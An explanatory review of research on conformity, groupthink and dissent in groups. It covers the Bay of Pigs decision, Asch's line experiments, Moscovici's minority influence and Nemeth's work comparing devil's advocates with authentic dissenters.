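# Devil's advocates, dialectical inquiry and authentic dissent in groups

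## Why groups try to create disagreement

Committees, juries, company boards and cabinets sometimes settle on an answer before anyone has examined it properly. One common remedy is to create disagreement on purpose, usually by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against whatever the group favours. Researchers in psychology and management have compared devil's advocates with staged debates between rival plans and with disagreement from people who actually hold another view. Their results depend a good deal on which kind of disagreement a group gets and on what the researchers chose to measure.

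The Bay of Pigs invasion is the standard example of a group agreeing too early. On 17 April 1961 a small force of armed Cuban exiles landed on the south coast of Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Cuban forces defeated them after three days of heavy fighting, according to *Abortive Invasion Attempt by Anti-Castro Exiles* (Keesing's Record of World Events, 1961). The CIA had planned the operation, and President John F. Kennedy had approved it after a series of meetings with his advisers. One adviser, Arthur Schlesinger, told Kennedy in writing that he thought it was a mistake, but by his own later account he raised only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. *Groupthink*, the 1971 essay by the psychologist Irving Janis that made the case famous, recounts that at the most important meeting Kennedy asked the advisers in turn to vote for or against the plan, and passed over Schlesinger.

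Official papers show that the group did contain some disagreement. The US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States* volume on Cuba, 1961–1962, reproduces a general's notes of a meeting on 4 April at which Senator William Fulbright and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, spoke against the plan. The general wrote up the notes on 9 May, after the invasion had failed, so hindsight may have influenced them. The day after the meeting, Schlesinger apologised to Kennedy for not having given "a properly ordered answer" when the president asked his opinion after it. He narrowly opposed the landing, judging its risks slightly greater than those of calling it off. In an earlier memorandum to Kennedy, he had warned that the world would blame the United States however well it disguised its part. But the members never had to stop and answer these objections as a group. Janis writes that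 when Fulbright finished speaking, Kennedy went on to the next item without asking for reactions.

### Two reasons for going along

*A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) defines conformity as people adjusting their behaviour, opinions and attitudes to match those of a majority, even when they hold a different view. It cites a meta-analysis of 125 experiments modelled on Solomon Asch's line-judging task, in which one participant hears several others give the same wrong answer. The average effect size was 0.89, which is large by the usual standards of psychology.

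People conform for two reasons. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) gave them their usual names. Normative influence is the pull to meet other people's expectations and so keep their approval. Informational influence is the pull to accept what others say as evidence about reality. Suppose five colleagues vote yes and a sixth, who had doubts, also votes yes. She may want to avoid a scene, or she may think the other five probably know something she doesn't. Her colleagues can't tell which from her vote.

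Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the wish to fit in from the use of other people's answers as information. They had 101 students at New York University match lines by length after seeing or hearing what seemed to be three others' honest answers, which were unanimous and wrong on 12 of every 18 trials. In the face-to-face version, the three others were secretly working for the experimenters. In the anonymous version, four real participants sat behind partitions and pressed buttons to answer, and the experimenters faked the others' answers with lights on each student's panel. Over two series of 18 trials, students made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the false majority when face to face and 5.92 when behind partitions. People who judge the lines alone make fewer than one, so the false answers still had a good deal of influence on the students behind partitions. Deutsch and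 Gerard put this down to students treating the others' answers as information. That reading is a bit shaky, because many of the students behind partitions did not realise that nobody could identify their answers.

The evidence for normative influence is stronger. The experimenters told another set of students, also behind partitions, that they belonged to one of twenty groups competing for theatre tickets, and that every error would count against their group. Even so, these students followed the others into wrong answers more than twice as often as students in the ordinary anonymous condition, averaging 12.47 errors. Seven of the fifteen mentioned, unprompted, a sense of obligation to the other members, which nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition did. Writing an answer on a signed sheet before seeing anyone else's cut average errors sharply, to 2.52 face to face and 1.38 behind partitions.

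BC Open Textbooks' *Influencing and Conforming* explains that informational influence normally changes what people privately believe, whereas someone who conforms for approval may still disagree in silence. A better procedure might get these silent dissenters to speak, but if the members have persuaded one another, the group may have no dissenters left.

Real groups probably mix the two. Capuano and Chekroun describe a 2021 experiment in which 241 students voted on a jury case before and after discussing it. Changes in how the students rated the evidence accounted for some but not all of the change in their votes. The majority usually wins in any case. In an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, says that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost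 90 percent of the time, which she takes as a sign of the majority's power. One would expect roughly the same figure if most first majorities had read the evidence correctly, so it doesn't show how often juries go wrong.

### Groupthink

Janis gave the failure its popular name, groupthink. He meant the way people think when the wish to agree becomes so strong in a close-knit group that it overrides a realistic look at the alternatives. He modelled the word on George Orwell's newspeak and meant it to be unflattering. He distinguished groupthink from ordinary caving in, where members keep quiet on purpose because they fear punishment. In groupthink, he thought, members have absorbed the group's norms so thoroughly that they go easy on its ideas even in their private thoughts.

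Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group can't fail, that it is morally right and that everyone agrees. They explain away warnings and hold crude stereotypes of their opponents. They pressure anyone who voices doubt, censor their own doubts, and some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader. Robert Kennedy acted as one when he took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him that the president had made up his mind. Janis argued that such a group considers few options, does not re-examine the drawbacks of the one it prefers, consults few experts and makes no plans in case its choice fails.

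For evidence, Irving Janis compared disasters (the Bay of Pigs, the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, and the escalations in Korea and Vietnam) with two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. The missile crisis mattered most to his argument because Kennedy handled it with almost the same advisers as the Bay of Pigs, after changing how the group worked. This suggests that groups can make better decisions by changing their procedures.

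Janis's theory of groupthink has not held up well as a whole. Janis thought that cohesion, the closeness of the group, was the main cause, but Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed eleven laboratory studies along with the historical analyses and found little support for that. In several experiments, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of looser ones, the reverse of the prediction. In 2000, Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions in a single experiment. Two results matched the predictions and seven were significantly in the opposite direction, as Aldag (2022) reports in *Groupthink – a monument to truthiness?* Aldag, a critic of the theory for decades, thinks it survives because it makes a good story. Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, found that much of the newer evidence on these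 decisions, which were among Janis's original cases, does not support his account. That evidence includes declassified documents.

Esser was less critical, and thought it too early to accept or reject the theory. Turner and Pratkanis (1998) noted in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, their introduction to a special journal issue, that contributors with widely different opinions were all relying on the same evidence.

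The best-supported part of the theory is the claim that a directive leader narrows the discussion. Esser found fairly consistent evidence that groups with such leaders mention fewer facts and propose fewer solutions. Nobody in this dispute denies that groups can overvalue agreement. Aldag objects that psychologists knew this long before 1971, and that showing it again does not confirm Janis's whole chain of causes and symptoms. The case for creating disagreement can therefore rest on the narrower claim that groups can overvalue agreement.

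Governments still use the term "groupthink" and its proposed remedies. The UK's Covid-19 inquiry concluded that the groups advising ministers before the pandemic had too little freedom to dissent and that groupthink often undermined their advice, The Independent reported. The inquiry recommended that the civil service regularly bring in outside "red teams" to attack plans, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

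### Three remedies

Janis proposed nine remedies for groupthink but cautioned that they were hypothetical, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*. He recommended that leaders hold back their own preferences, that outside experts challenge the core members, and that at least one member play devil's advocate at every meeting that weighs alternatives, challenging the majority's case as a good lawyer would. Most experiments since then have compared three approaches.

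One remedy is to leave real disagreement in the group and make it easier to voice. Researchers call such disagreement authentic dissent when a member voices it without being asked to and the others think the member is sincere. Schlesinger was an authentic dissenter, and a chairman who had called on him would have been using this remedy. It works only if someone in the group disagrees. Janis warned that open objections could drag out a debate when a crisis calls for speed, and could leave people feeling rejected, depressed or angry.

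Another way to create disagreement is to assign it. In devil's advocacy, somebody has the job of criticising the favoured proposal, without having to offer an alternative. The result is assigned dissent (some researchers say contrived dissent), which a person voices because they were given the role. Any group can do this, even a unanimous one, and nobody need take the criticism personally, but members may not take it seriously either. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, told the alumni magazine that an appointed critic soon gets typecast and that colleagues then hear the criticism as scripted. Course notes by Collins, *Improving deliberation*, call the research on devil's advocates mixed and ask whether listeners give less weight to an objection that the speaker may not believe.

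Nemeth thinks groups do worse than discount an appointed critic's arguments. In her view, people are prompted to think afresh by knowing that someone else sincerely believes something different, and a person playing a role can't give them that, however good the arguments. Informational influence gives one reason to think she might be right. When a sincere colleague objects, the group hears an argument and also learns that somebody who has read the same papers remains unconvinced, whereas an appointed critic supplies only the argument. How much that difference matters is a question for experiments.

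The remaining approach is dialectical inquiry, in which the group hears a plan and a counterplan based on opposite assumptions and debates both before deciding. Unlike a devil's advocate, the critics must propose a worked-out alternative. Their disagreement is still assigned, though, so the doubt about sincerity applies to them as well.

### What the experiments measure

A claim that dissent "works" can mean at least three things: that individuals think differently afterwards, that the group searches and discusses more widely, or that the final decision is better. Dissent can have one of these effects without the others, and quite a few disagreements in this field are between people who measured different things.

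To find out what individuals think, researchers question them privately after the discussion, because people conform more in public than in private. They ask whether members really agree with the group's choice and how confident they feel, or have them write down their own thoughts on the problem. To study the discussion itself, researchers record it and count the facts, solutions and statements of disagreement that come up. Some give each member a fact that nobody else has, so that an observer can check whether anyone mentions it.

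Decision quality is the hardest of the three to measure. Some tasks have an expert answer to compare against. In one, a group ranks the items saved from a burning ship by their value for survival, and the experimenters compare the ranking with one made by experts. But a ranking task gives the group its options, so it can't show whether dissent helps people think of new ones. Open-ended problems can show this, but they need judges, who don't always agree. Esser describes a study in which five raters scored groups' ideas for recruiting students to a university. Average agreement between raters ranged from .50 to .76, where 1 is perfect, depending on which quality they were scoring.

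In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, one of those Esser reviewed, groups under directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the one the leader preferred. Asked privately, their members agreed with that solution less than members of other groups did, though a record of the decision alone would have suggested consensus. Confidence can also mislead. In a 1984 study by Michael Callaway and Esser, the most cohesive groups were the most confident, but groups with moderate cohesion made the best decisions.

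There is some evidence that wider discussion leads to better choices. Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth scored 19 international crises that US presidents had handled and found that the more flawed the decision-making was, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests. But this is a correlation across a small number of historical cases, and Janis had a theory at stake. Experiments that count only facts and solutions, such as Matie Flowers's 1977 test of groupthink, don't measure whether the decisions were better.

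### Why experimenters script dissent

Many of these experiments rely on a confederate, a person who poses as a participant but follows the experimenter's script. Deutsch and Gerard called theirs "stooges". In their partitioned version, they replaced the stooges with a hidden assistant, who switched on the lights that supposedly showed the other students' answers.

Researchers use deception so that they can control the disagreement. If they only watched ordinary committees and found that those with a dissenter made better decisions, the dissent might not be the cause. The dissenters might have been cleverer than average, the committees more tolerant, or the problems easier to argue about. With a confederate, researchers can choose at random which groups meet dissent, and control when it comes and how it is worded. The method is especially good for comparing real with assigned disagreement,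 because the same actor can make the same objections as an ordinary member in one group and as someone the group has watched being given the role in another. If the two groups then behave differently, the difference can't come from the arguments.

The "authentic" dissenter in a laboratory is usually acting. The dissent still counts as authentic because the definition depends on what the other members believe, and they believe nobody asked this person to object. A performance may not capture everything about sincere disagreement, since a sincere dissenter can improvise, get annoyed or be won over, and a script limits all of that.

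The actors may also affect the results. Capuano and Chekroun include a 2010 study in which Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai reproduced Asch's line task in Japan without actors. Women conformed at rates close to those Asch found, while men hardly conformed at all. The study had only 26 participants, so it can't settle much about differences between men and women.

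## How one ally weakens a unanimous majority

The psychologist Solomon Asch wanted to know what people do when everyone else in the room denies something they can plainly see. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment in which seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom. The experimenter showed them a card with one vertical line and a card with three, and each student in turn called out which of the three was the same length as the first. All but one of the students were working with the experimenter. They gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 trials and answered correctly on the other six so that the real participant would not suspect them.

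The pressure was fairly mild. In a fuller report, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), Asch explains that the confederates left the next-to-last seat for the participant, so he heard nearly everyone else answer first. They spoke firmly, but Asch had told them not to argue with the participant, look straight at him or act surprised at his answers. The wrong lines were off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches, and students who judged the lines alone made mistakes less than 1 percent of the time.

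The 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer on 36.8 percent of the 12 rigged trials. About a quarter of them never did, while a few did almost every time. Asch then varied the number of opponents. One opponent had little effect, with an error rate of 3.6 percent, but the rate rose to 13.6 percent with two opponents and 31.8 percent with three. Larger majorities, including one of fifteen, had about the same effect as three.

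### How much people really conformed

The error rate varies between studies, but the effect is not limited to Asch's students. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) cite a meta-analysis by Rod Bond and Peter Smith that found an average error rate of 25 percent across 44 strict replications, most of them with male students in the United States. In Franzen and Mader's own replication at the University of Bern, each participant sat with five confederates, who gave wrong answers on six of ten trials. Participants followed them 33 percent of the time. A separate group, who earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer, followed them 25 percent of the time.

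Franzen and Mader made several of their line comparisons fairly difficult, and nobody in their study judged the lines alone, so some of the errors may have come from honest uncertainty. Error rates ranged from 10 percent on one trial to 47 percent on another. Franzen and Mader also asked five questions about Swiss politics. When asked whether trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of participants said yes after all the confederates said yes, compared with 29 percent after all the confederates said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

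Several psychologists object to the textbook lesson from Asch's conformity experiments. Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, point out that his participants dissented about twice for every time they conformed, even though standing out was embarrassing and nothing important depended on the length of a line. Hodges (2014), in *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, notes that the typical participant disagreed with the group nine times and agreed three times. He thinks participants were trying to tell the truth, and agreed now and then to show the others that they took them seriously. He doubts that they did this consciously, so it would be hard to check by asking them. Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, thinks that social psychology favours gloomy accounts of human nature and that teachers present Asch's mixed result as a simple one. In this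 case Lönnqvist alleges selective emphasis, not fabrication.

The objection has some merit, but a rise in errors from under 1 percent to more than a third is large for a task this easy. The objection also barely weakens the experiments with allies, because these compare how people respond to a majority with and without another dissenter in the room.

### Adding an ally

Asch gave some participants a partner who answered truthfully, either a second real participant or a confederate told to give the right answer every time. Participants with a partner made errors roughly 9 percent of the time, a quarter as often as those who faced a unanimous majority alone.

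Textbooks often give a lower figure of about 5 percent. *Conformity and Deviance*, a textbook chapter on small groups, reports separate rates of 5.5 percent with the confederate and 10.4 percent with the second real participant, which Asch's 1955 article combines. The gap makes sense because the confederate never wavered, while a real participant was under the same pressure and could give in. An ally probably helps more when the other person can count on him.

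A partner who answers correctly breaks the majority's unanimity and also confirms what the participant sees. To find out which of these mattered, Asch introduced a dissenter who disagreed with the majority but was also wrong. In one version, the majority chose the line furthest from the correct length and the dissenter chose the one in between. The majority's influence fell by about a third. Participants still made errors, but most were now moderate, so the dissenter seems to have offered them a compromise.

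In the other version, the majority chose the in-between line and the dissenter chose the worst one. Errors dropped to 9 percent, and no participant chose the worst line. Although this dissenter was further from the right answer than the majority, he reduced errors about as much as a truthful partner did. Asch concluded that dissent in itself makes people more independent.

Outside the laboratory, an ally may not be enough. Schlesinger did not press his own doubts at the meeting even after Senator Fulbright attacked the Bay of Pigs plan. Everyone in Asch's experiments, by contrast, had to answer aloud in turn, so a participant emboldened by an ally could dissent immediately. Kennedy also asked his advisers for their opinions in turn, but he never called on Schlesinger. To benefit from one person's dissent, a chairman may have to ask everyone else for their opinions too.

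### Whether the ally must be competent or sincere

In 1971, Vernon Allen and John Levine tested whether an ally's competence affects how much he reduces conformity. One ally wore thick glasses and complained that he could not see the lines very well, so his answers were poor evidence about their length. Participants with this ally still conformed less than those who faced a unanimous majority, but an ally with good eyesight reduced conformity more. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the ally with good eyesight reduced both informational and normative influence, because he gave participants a reason to trust their own eyes and spared them from disagreeing alone. The ally in thick glasses mainly reduced normative influence.

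These experiments leave open whether the ally has to be sincere. As far as the participants knew, every ally was an ordinary student saying what he saw. A proper test needs an ally who the participants know was told to disagree. Such an ally might help a little, since the participant would still not be disagreeing alone. But his answers would give no evidence about the lines, and his disagreement might not make anyone else's look more normal if everybody knew he was following instructions.

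### After the ally has gone

Groups can't always keep a dissenter in the room, so it matters whether the independence people gain from an ally lasts without one. In one of Asch's experiments, the partner answered correctly for the first six trials, and 18 of the 27 participants were completely independent in those trials. When the partner then joined the majority, errors rose abruptly to about the level of people who had never had a partner. Asch was surprised that standing up to the group for six trials had not made the participants more independent.

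Asch suspected that the desertion itself had caused some of the errors, so he ran the experiment again with a partner who left the room, after the experimenter had announced that he had an appointment with the dean. Errors rose after the partner left, but less than they did after a desertion. In another version, all the confederates began by answering correctly and then switched to the wrong answer one by one, leaving the participant alone on the sixth trial. Participants almost always answered independently as long as at least one other person still gave the correct answer.

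An ally who joins late can also help. According to *Conformity and Deviance*, when a confederate who had been siding with the majority switched to the right answer, the error rate was 8.7 percent.

Nemeth and Chiles (1988), in *Modelling courage*, found a stronger lasting effect with a different kind of dissenter. Participants sat in groups of four and judged the colour of blue slides, a task the psychologist Serge Moscovici had used to study how minorities persuade. In some groups one person called the slides green every time, in others one person did so only some of the time, and in the rest nobody dissented. Later, the participants judged red slides while a majority repeatedly called them orange. Those who had heard someone dissent conformed much less than those who had not, and those who had heard the consistent dissenter were almost completely independent.

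This dissenter disagreed with the participants and was wrong, so he was not an ally. But they saw him hold to an unpopular answer, which may be why Nemeth and Chiles mentioned courage in their title. The influence of example would also help to explain Asch's results, since the partner who deserted had shown participants how to give in, while the one who left for his appointment had not. But the two experiments differ in so many ways that this is only a possible explanation. Both parts of the study by Nemeth and Chiles used colours that people could easily see, which is very different from contradicting one's manager.

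### Freeing a view and changing it

An ally in these experiments helps participants report what they already see. They have looked at the lines and formed a view before anyone speaks, so the ally need not give them a new idea or even a reason. In *Minority Influence Theory*, Nemeth argues that dissenters free other people to say what they believe and also stimulate divergent thinking, meaning that people consider more sides of a question, including options nobody has proposed. Asch's task could show only the first benefit because one of its three lines was plainly correct, which left nothing to discover.

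Asch's interviews suggest that an ally can free people from the majority in more than one way. Some of the participants who gave in knew the right answer but kept quiet, for instance to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results. Others quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. *Conformity and Deviance* adds that a small number said they had seen the wrong line as the match. An ally makes it easier for people who are hiding their view to speak, and restores the confidence of people who have begun to doubt their eyes, so both end up with the view they started with.

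Participants usually felt warmly towards the partner and said he gave them confidence, but they denied that he was the reason for their independence. The error rates show that many of them were wrong. Those who yielded also all underestimated how often they had done so. A group can't find out whether a dissenter made a difference just by asking its members.

A public reason for a view can also give people cover to express it. *Justifying Dissent* (2023) uses the example of a credible study suggesting that cutting police budgets would increase violent crime. Someone who already opposed the cuts might then say so openly, because listeners could attribute the opinion to the study instead of to racial intolerance.

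The distinction between freeing a view and changing it is less clear when a question has no obvious answer. Levitan and Verhulst (2015), in *Conformity in Groups*, asked 46 American undergraduates for their views on 30 political questions, first privately, then aloud after three confederates had answered without giving reasons, and then privately again. Excluding cases where a student already agreed with the group, the students moved towards the group on 57 percent of the questions and away from it on 7 percent. When they were alone again, they moved only part of the way back. In a second experiment, some of the change lasted for weeks.

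Levitan and Verhulst also compared unanimous groups with groups whose members gave slightly different answers with the same average. Students were about 9 percentage points more likely to conform to a unanimous group, and also more likely to change their view privately. The benefit of breaking unanimity looks small compared with Asch's result, but the confederates in the mixed groups disagreed only slightly, and none necessarily took the student's side.

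On questions like these, a dissenter may keep people from adopting a view merely because everyone else seems to hold it, so the timing of the dissent matters. Early in a meeting, members may still hold the doubts they came with, and one objection can bring them out. Later, some may have come to share the group's view and have no doubts left to voice. To influence those members, a dissenter would have to get them to reconsider the question.

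## What a persistent minority does to the thinking of the majority

Moscovici thought that psychologists had focused too much on how groups keep people in line and too little on how groups change their minds. He wanted to know how people who begin with no authority and few supporters sometimes win everyone else over. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) gives Galileo and the suffragettes as examples.

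### A minority that calls blue green

In 1969 Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux reversed Asch's experiment by making the confederates the minority. Two confederates sat with four real participants, and all six named the colours of blue slides that differed only in brightness. Everyone had first taken a colour-vision test, so nobody could attribute the confederates' answers to colour blindness. There were 172 participants, all women, and each group judged 36 slides, according to tutor2u's *Minority Influence*. In some groups the confederates called every slide green, and in others they called 24 green and 12 blue.

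Participants who sat with the consistent confederates called the slides green 8.42 percent of the time, compared with 1.25 percent for those with the inconsistent confederates and 0.25 percent in a control group with no confederates. The difference between the last two figures was small enough to be chance. The 8.42 percent is much lower than the 37 percent in Asch's experiment, but Asch's participants faced a whole room alone, while each of these women had three others with her who could also see that the slides were blue.

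Afterwards each woman took part in what seemed to be a separate study. Alone with the experimenter, she named the colours of disks that ran from blue to green. Women who had heard the consistent minority began to say "green" earlier in the series than the control group did. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, add that this shift was stronger among those who had never given way during the group session. The minority seemed to have affected people who gave no sign of it at the time.

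In Moscovici's explanation, consistency matters because a minority has few other ways to influence the majority. Two people can't do much to punish the other four, and agreeing with them offers no safety in numbers. But they can show that they are certain and won't bargain, and the others then have to account for that certainty. Moscovici and Personnaz explain that they normally used two confederates because participants could have dismissed one as an eccentric who had misunderstood the task. When two people independently give the same odd answer, it is harder to dismiss the idea that something about the slide prompted it. If the two change their answer from slide to slide, they just seem to be guessing.

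A minority can be consistent in this sense without giving the same answer every time. In a 1974 experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki, which Butera and colleagues describe, some confederates called the bright slides green and the dim ones green-blue, or the other way round. These confederates drew more green answers from participants than confederates who called every slide green, and participants thought them more confident. Their answers varied with brightness, which everyone could see, so they looked like judgements, whereas repeating the same word every time can look like stubbornness.

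The number of confederates still mattered a great deal. In 1976 Moscovici and Lage compared two confederates facing four participants with four confederates facing two. Consistent pairs drew green answers 10.07 percent of the time, and consistent groups of four drew them 40.16 percent of the time. Inconsistent groups of four still drew 12.07 percent, but inconsistent pairs had no effect, so only the minority had to be consistent to have any influence.

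Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, argue that majority and minority influence differ only in amount. Their formula for influence is I = sN^t, where N is the number of people pressing a view, s is the impact one person would have in that situation, and t is an exponent below 1, so each extra person adds less than the one before. If t is 0.5, as in several of the data sets they fitted, four people have twice the influence of one. Each member of a larger group also feels less outside pressure, because the group shares it.

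The evidence on the size of minorities is thinner. Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott (1977) placed one to four confederates, who called blue slides "blue-green", in groups with six real participants. Three confederates had more influence than one or two, which roughly fits the formula. But participants answered aloud, so each one who agreed with the confederates enlarged the minority for the rest, and Latane and Wolf admit that this prevents a precise estimate. They also say that their theory does not predict when a public change of answer becomes a private change of mind. The theory therefore can't settle whether minorities affect people's thinking differently from majorities, which was Moscovici's main claim.

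### Conversion theory

Suppose a woman sees a blue slide and most of her group calls it green. According to Moscovici's conversion theory, she wonders why she doesn't see what the others see, and compares her answer with theirs without looking much harder at the slide. She may agree with them in public, but she keeps her own view in private. Moscovici called this compliance.

Now suppose that only two of the others call the slide green. At first she assumes they are wrong. If they persist, she begins to suspect they may be right, and she examines the slide itself to check. She still avoids saying "green", because that would make her a deviant too. But the checking can change what she sees or believes, and this change, called conversion, comes out later, in private or on a related question. The theory therefore predicts that majorities mainly change what people say, while minorities mainly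 change what they privately think.

Moscovici and Personnaz tested whether conversion changes what people see. After looking at a blue slide, people who turn to a white screen see a yellow-orange afterimage, and after a green slide they see a red-purple one. The 46 women who took part, students in Paris, did not know this, so they could not adjust their reports to match. Ten were a control group who answered in private and heard nobody else's judgement. The other 36 watched a blue slide that a confederate kept calling green. The experimenter told half of these women that 81.8 percent of earlier participants had agreed with the confederate, and told the other half that only 18.2 percent had. Only the women who thought the confederate belonged to a minority reported afterimages closer to red-purple, the afterimage of green, and the shift was clearest after she had left the room. A second experiment,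 with 14 women in each condition, gave the same result.

Other researchers could not reproduce the pattern. Doms and Van Avermaet found the same shift whether the confederate spoke for a majority or a minority. Sorrentino, King and Leo, who tested only a minority, found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin later suggested that the original slide let through a good deal of green light, so participants who looked harder because of the confederate's odd answer would see more green. When he used a pure blue slide, the afterimages shifted the other way, again regardless of whether the confederate represented a majority or a minority. The slide therefore probably produced the most striking evidence for conversion.

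Moscovici and Personnaz had called their findings provisional. In a note added at proof stage, they replied that even a complete refutation would not show that the two kinds of influence are identical, since "There are limits to what the laboratory can say against reality." This defence is weak because the theory's best evidence came from the laboratory.

A meta-analysis by Wendy Wood and colleagues (1994) partly supports conversion theory. It found that minorities generally have more influence on private and indirect measures than on public ones, as Moscovici had said. But it also found that majorities change private opinions, which he had said they mostly don't.

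### Nemeth's argument

Charlan Nemeth recalls in *The power of the minority* (Psychology Review) that she went to Paris in the late 1960s to work with Moscovici. Most of the research that followed was about who prevailed, in public or in private. In 1986 Nemeth proposed studying instead how people think after encountering disagreement, whether or not they end up agreeing.

Nemeth's argument begins with stress. People who find the majority against them assume that it is probably right and fear its disapproval if they hold out. Stress narrows their attention to the majority's position, so they neglect other possibilities. Nemeth calls this convergent thinking. People who face a dissenting minority are under less stress, because they assume that the minority is wrong and can't do much to them. Yet its persistence gives them a reason to look at the question again. Because they are calmer, they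 look more widely and may notice facts and options that neither side has mentioned. Nemeth credits dissent with this divergent thinking.

In Nemeth's account, a dissenter can help a group even when he is wrong. His main contribution is to get the others to look for answers again, and they may find one better than either his or the majority's. Moscovici thought that people examine what the minority is claiming, whereas Nemeth thought that they examine the whole issue.

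Nemeth and Wachtler (1983), in *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence*, had already tested part of this. Groups of six saw a simple figure next to six complicated ones, and had to find every complicated figure with the simple one hidden inside it. Three of the six contained it, one easy to spot and two hard. Either a majority of four confederates or a minority of two all gave the same pair of answers, the easy figure and a difficult one. The difficult choice was right in some groups and wrong in others.

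Participants copied the confederates' two answers more often when the confederates were in the majority. When the confederates were in the minority, participants more often found hidden figures that nobody had pointed out to them. They did not give more wrong answers of their own, so they weren't just guessing more freely. The pattern was the same whether the confederates were right or wrong, which is good evidence for Nemeth's most surprising claim. But the study tested individuals on a puzzle with correct answers, and the groups did not have to decide anything together.

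Butera and colleagues list further experiments in which minorities led people to recall more words from a recording, try more strategies on a problem and look for information on all sides of an issue. The confederates in this research posed as sincere, so the results can't show whether an assigned critic would be as effective. Nemeth took up that question in 2001.

Convergent thinking is also useful for some tasks, such as checking a column of figures. Peterson and Nemeth (1996), in *Focus versus flexibility*, found that minorities encouraged people to move between several perspectives, while majorities could improve performance on a task that required concentrating on one dimension.

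A dissenter can also seem too wrong to have any influence. In 1984 Gabriel Mugny ran a version of Asch's line task in which he told some participants that it involved optical illusions, and had them confirm with a ruler that lines that looked different were the same length. This gave them a ready explanation for any odd answer. The minority had no influence on these participants, in public or in private, but it did change the private judgements of participants who had not been warned. Mugny measured agreement with the minority, not divergent thinking. But if people re-examine a question because the minority might have a point, a dissenter whose mistake is easy to explain probably won't prompt much thought.

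The other half of Nemeth's argument, that majorities narrow thinking, has met more contrary evidence. Diane Mackie (1987) had students listen to a recorded debate on American military policy and then told them which side most students supported. Across four experiments, students who disagreed with the majority moved towards it in private, and the change lasted at least a week. Those who changed had also thought more about the majority's arguments, so they weren't just conforming. Martin and Miles Hewstone tried to reconcile such results in 2003, finding that people thought harder about a majority's message when it argued against their own interests, and harder about a minority's message when it didn't. *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, also by Martin and Hewstone, tested Nemeth's theory directly. It gave participants one solution to a problem, asked them to solve a second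 problem with a similar structure, and reported a result that contradicted the theory. Whether a minority or a majority makes people think harder seems to depend on the topic and on what they stand to lose.

### Dissent in working teams

Strangers looking at slides in an experiment have no history together, and their answers have no consequences. Carsten De Dreu and Michael West studied minority dissent in real organisations and reported in 2001 that work teams with more of it produced more innovations, but only if members took a large part in the team's decisions. They concluded that dissent stimulates new ideas and that participation leads the team to act on them. If one manager makes all the decisions, colleagues may think more creatively after an argument, but the team may not use their ideas.

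That makes sense, but a comparison of existing teams can't show that the dissent came first. Perhaps teams that try new things give their members more to disagree about.

Curşeu, Schruijer and Fodor (2017), in *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups*, found a similar condition among 537 students at a Dutch university who had worked in 92 groups for a semester. Each group drew a map of the links between twenty course concepts. The researchers scored each map's richness by multiplying the number of links by the number of kinds of link and dividing by the number of concepts. Members also rated how often one or two people had disagreed with the rest, and how much the group had accepted their own contributions. Dissent was associated with richer maps when acceptance was average or high, but not reliably when it was low.

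This result is fragile. On its own, dissent had almost no correlation with the richness of the maps (0.14, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The link emerged only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the proportion of women in the group. Without the adjustment for the proportion of women, it held only in the most accepting groups. Dissent is also least likely in those groups, since groups with more dissent tended to report less acceptance.

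Whether anyone dissents depends on both the team and the person. De Dreu and Beersma (2001), in *Minority Influence in Organizations*, describe a survey of consultants, engineers and managers in which people were more willing to dissent if their team had reacted well to dissent in the past, and less willing if the team had clear objectives. More opportunities to communicate made extraverts, but not introverts, more willing to disagree. A chairman who simply allows more time for discussion may therefore hear more only from people who already speak up.

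De Dreu and Beersma also expect a minority to have an easier time defending the existing way of doing things than arguing for change. People give more weight to possible losses than to possible gains, and they know more about the present arrangement than about the alternative. A minority that wants change has to push harder, which is likely to annoy its colleagues. Teams may therefore find it easiest to ignore the dissenters who could add the most to their thinking.

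### From wider thinking to a better decision

Nemeth's theory is mainly about how individuals think, and wider thinking need not lead a group to a better decision. *Minority Influence, Status, and the Generation of Novel Ideas* (2016) reports some support for the prediction that groups produce more novel ideas after exposure to minority views, and also when the dissenter has higher status. But novel ideas can be bad, a problem that Nemeth and Wachtler partly avoided by separating right answers from wrong ones.

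*Assets and Liabilities in Group Problem Solving* cites a 1952 experiment by Maier and Solem, who found that minority opinions had little influence on the solutions of leaderless groups, even when those opinions were correct. If dissenters who are right give up before the others have reconsidered, the group loses the correct answer as well as the stimulus to think.

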